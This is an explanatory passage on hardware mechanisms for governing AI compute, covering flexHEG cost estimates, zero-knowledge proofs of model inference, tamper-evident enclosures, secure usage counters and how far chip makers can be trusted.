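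Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a version of flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. They expect adapting existing tamper-evident seals and enclosures to take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing the guarantee processor to take 10 to 40 person-years. If flexHEG fits easily into existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. If it is built into new accelerators instead, it would take roughly four to eight years from when the manufacturer starts until those accelerators replace the old ones in leading AI work.

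The evaluation room might be replaced by zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. Cankaya cites a program called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one accelerator to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 accelerators in a data centre of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all of these passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. The proofs would take longer for larger models, and current methods don't exactly reproduce the rounding in an accelerator's arithmetic.

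The complete systems in these plans have not yet undergone attack tests. Petrie and Aarne include such tests in their development programme, and Cankaya wants critics to attack the design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

### Research needs

In their survey, O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to test existing protections on chips like those used for AI. Much of the work on tampering concerns smart cards and small microcontrollers, but an accelerator draws hundreds of watts and consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. An attacker might leave the pieces intact and attack the connections between them. Testing real accelerators may require the makers' help, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reconfigurable chips.

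The chip also needs secure memory that preserves a licence counter or a total of operations through a power cut. Ideally, only one trusted component can read or change these values. Write-once bits could count licences but not operations, and flash memory is too slow to record every operation. If the chip saved the total only once an hour, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and leave that use unrecorded.

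The survey describes two ways to stop an owner from gaining allowance by cutting the power. A capacitor could supply enough power to save the latest total when the electricity fails, although a designer would have to stop the owner from removing it. The chip could instead round the total up at every start, so that the owner loses part of their allowance with each power cut.

Researchers also need to find out how often protective enclosures raise false alarms. Even if each chip had one false alarm in ten years, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip, few owners would accept the system. The survey also calls for work on powering the enclosure's sensors during shipping.

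### Trust in the maker

Even if a chip protects a regulator from the chip's owner, its maker may still be able to exploit it. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that each chip generate its own key pair instead of receiving one from the factory. A registry would then list the public keys of all genuine chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them. If a key appeared on only one list, the other parties would know to ask about that chip. But matching lists wouldn't prove that the private keys are secret. A maker could build in a random number generator with predictable output and use it to work out the private keys, and the lists would still match.

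Inspecting the chip is harder. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. If inspectors examined 300 chips and found no difference, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the chips had been altered, by the same sampling formula Cankaya uses for records. This assumes the scan can detect the alteration. If a maker had changed the doping in every chip, scanning thousands more might not reveal it.

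A country subject to the rules may also help design the hardware. It could propose an enclosure that it secretly knows is vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. Publishing the design gives others a chance to find the weakness but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A reconfigurable chip makes it harder for the maker to plan such an attack. The maker supplies a regular grid of logic and another party later decides what each part does, so the maker can't easily know where to put a hidden circuit. The enclosure could also contain three guarantee processors from different makers, so that any two can outvote the third. Petrie and Aarne warn that this may increase the risk of sabotage, because one corrupt processor might be enough to interfere with the accelerator. In MIRI's evaluation room, each side brings its own computer, so neither has to inspect the other's.

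Owners also need assurance about what information leaves the chip. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave government agencies a way to listen in. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest publishing how the mechanisms work, so that owners can see what the chip sends out. Accelerator makers may object that this would expose their trade secrets. A separate guarantee processor would make publication easier, because its maker could release the full design without revealing anything about the accelerator.
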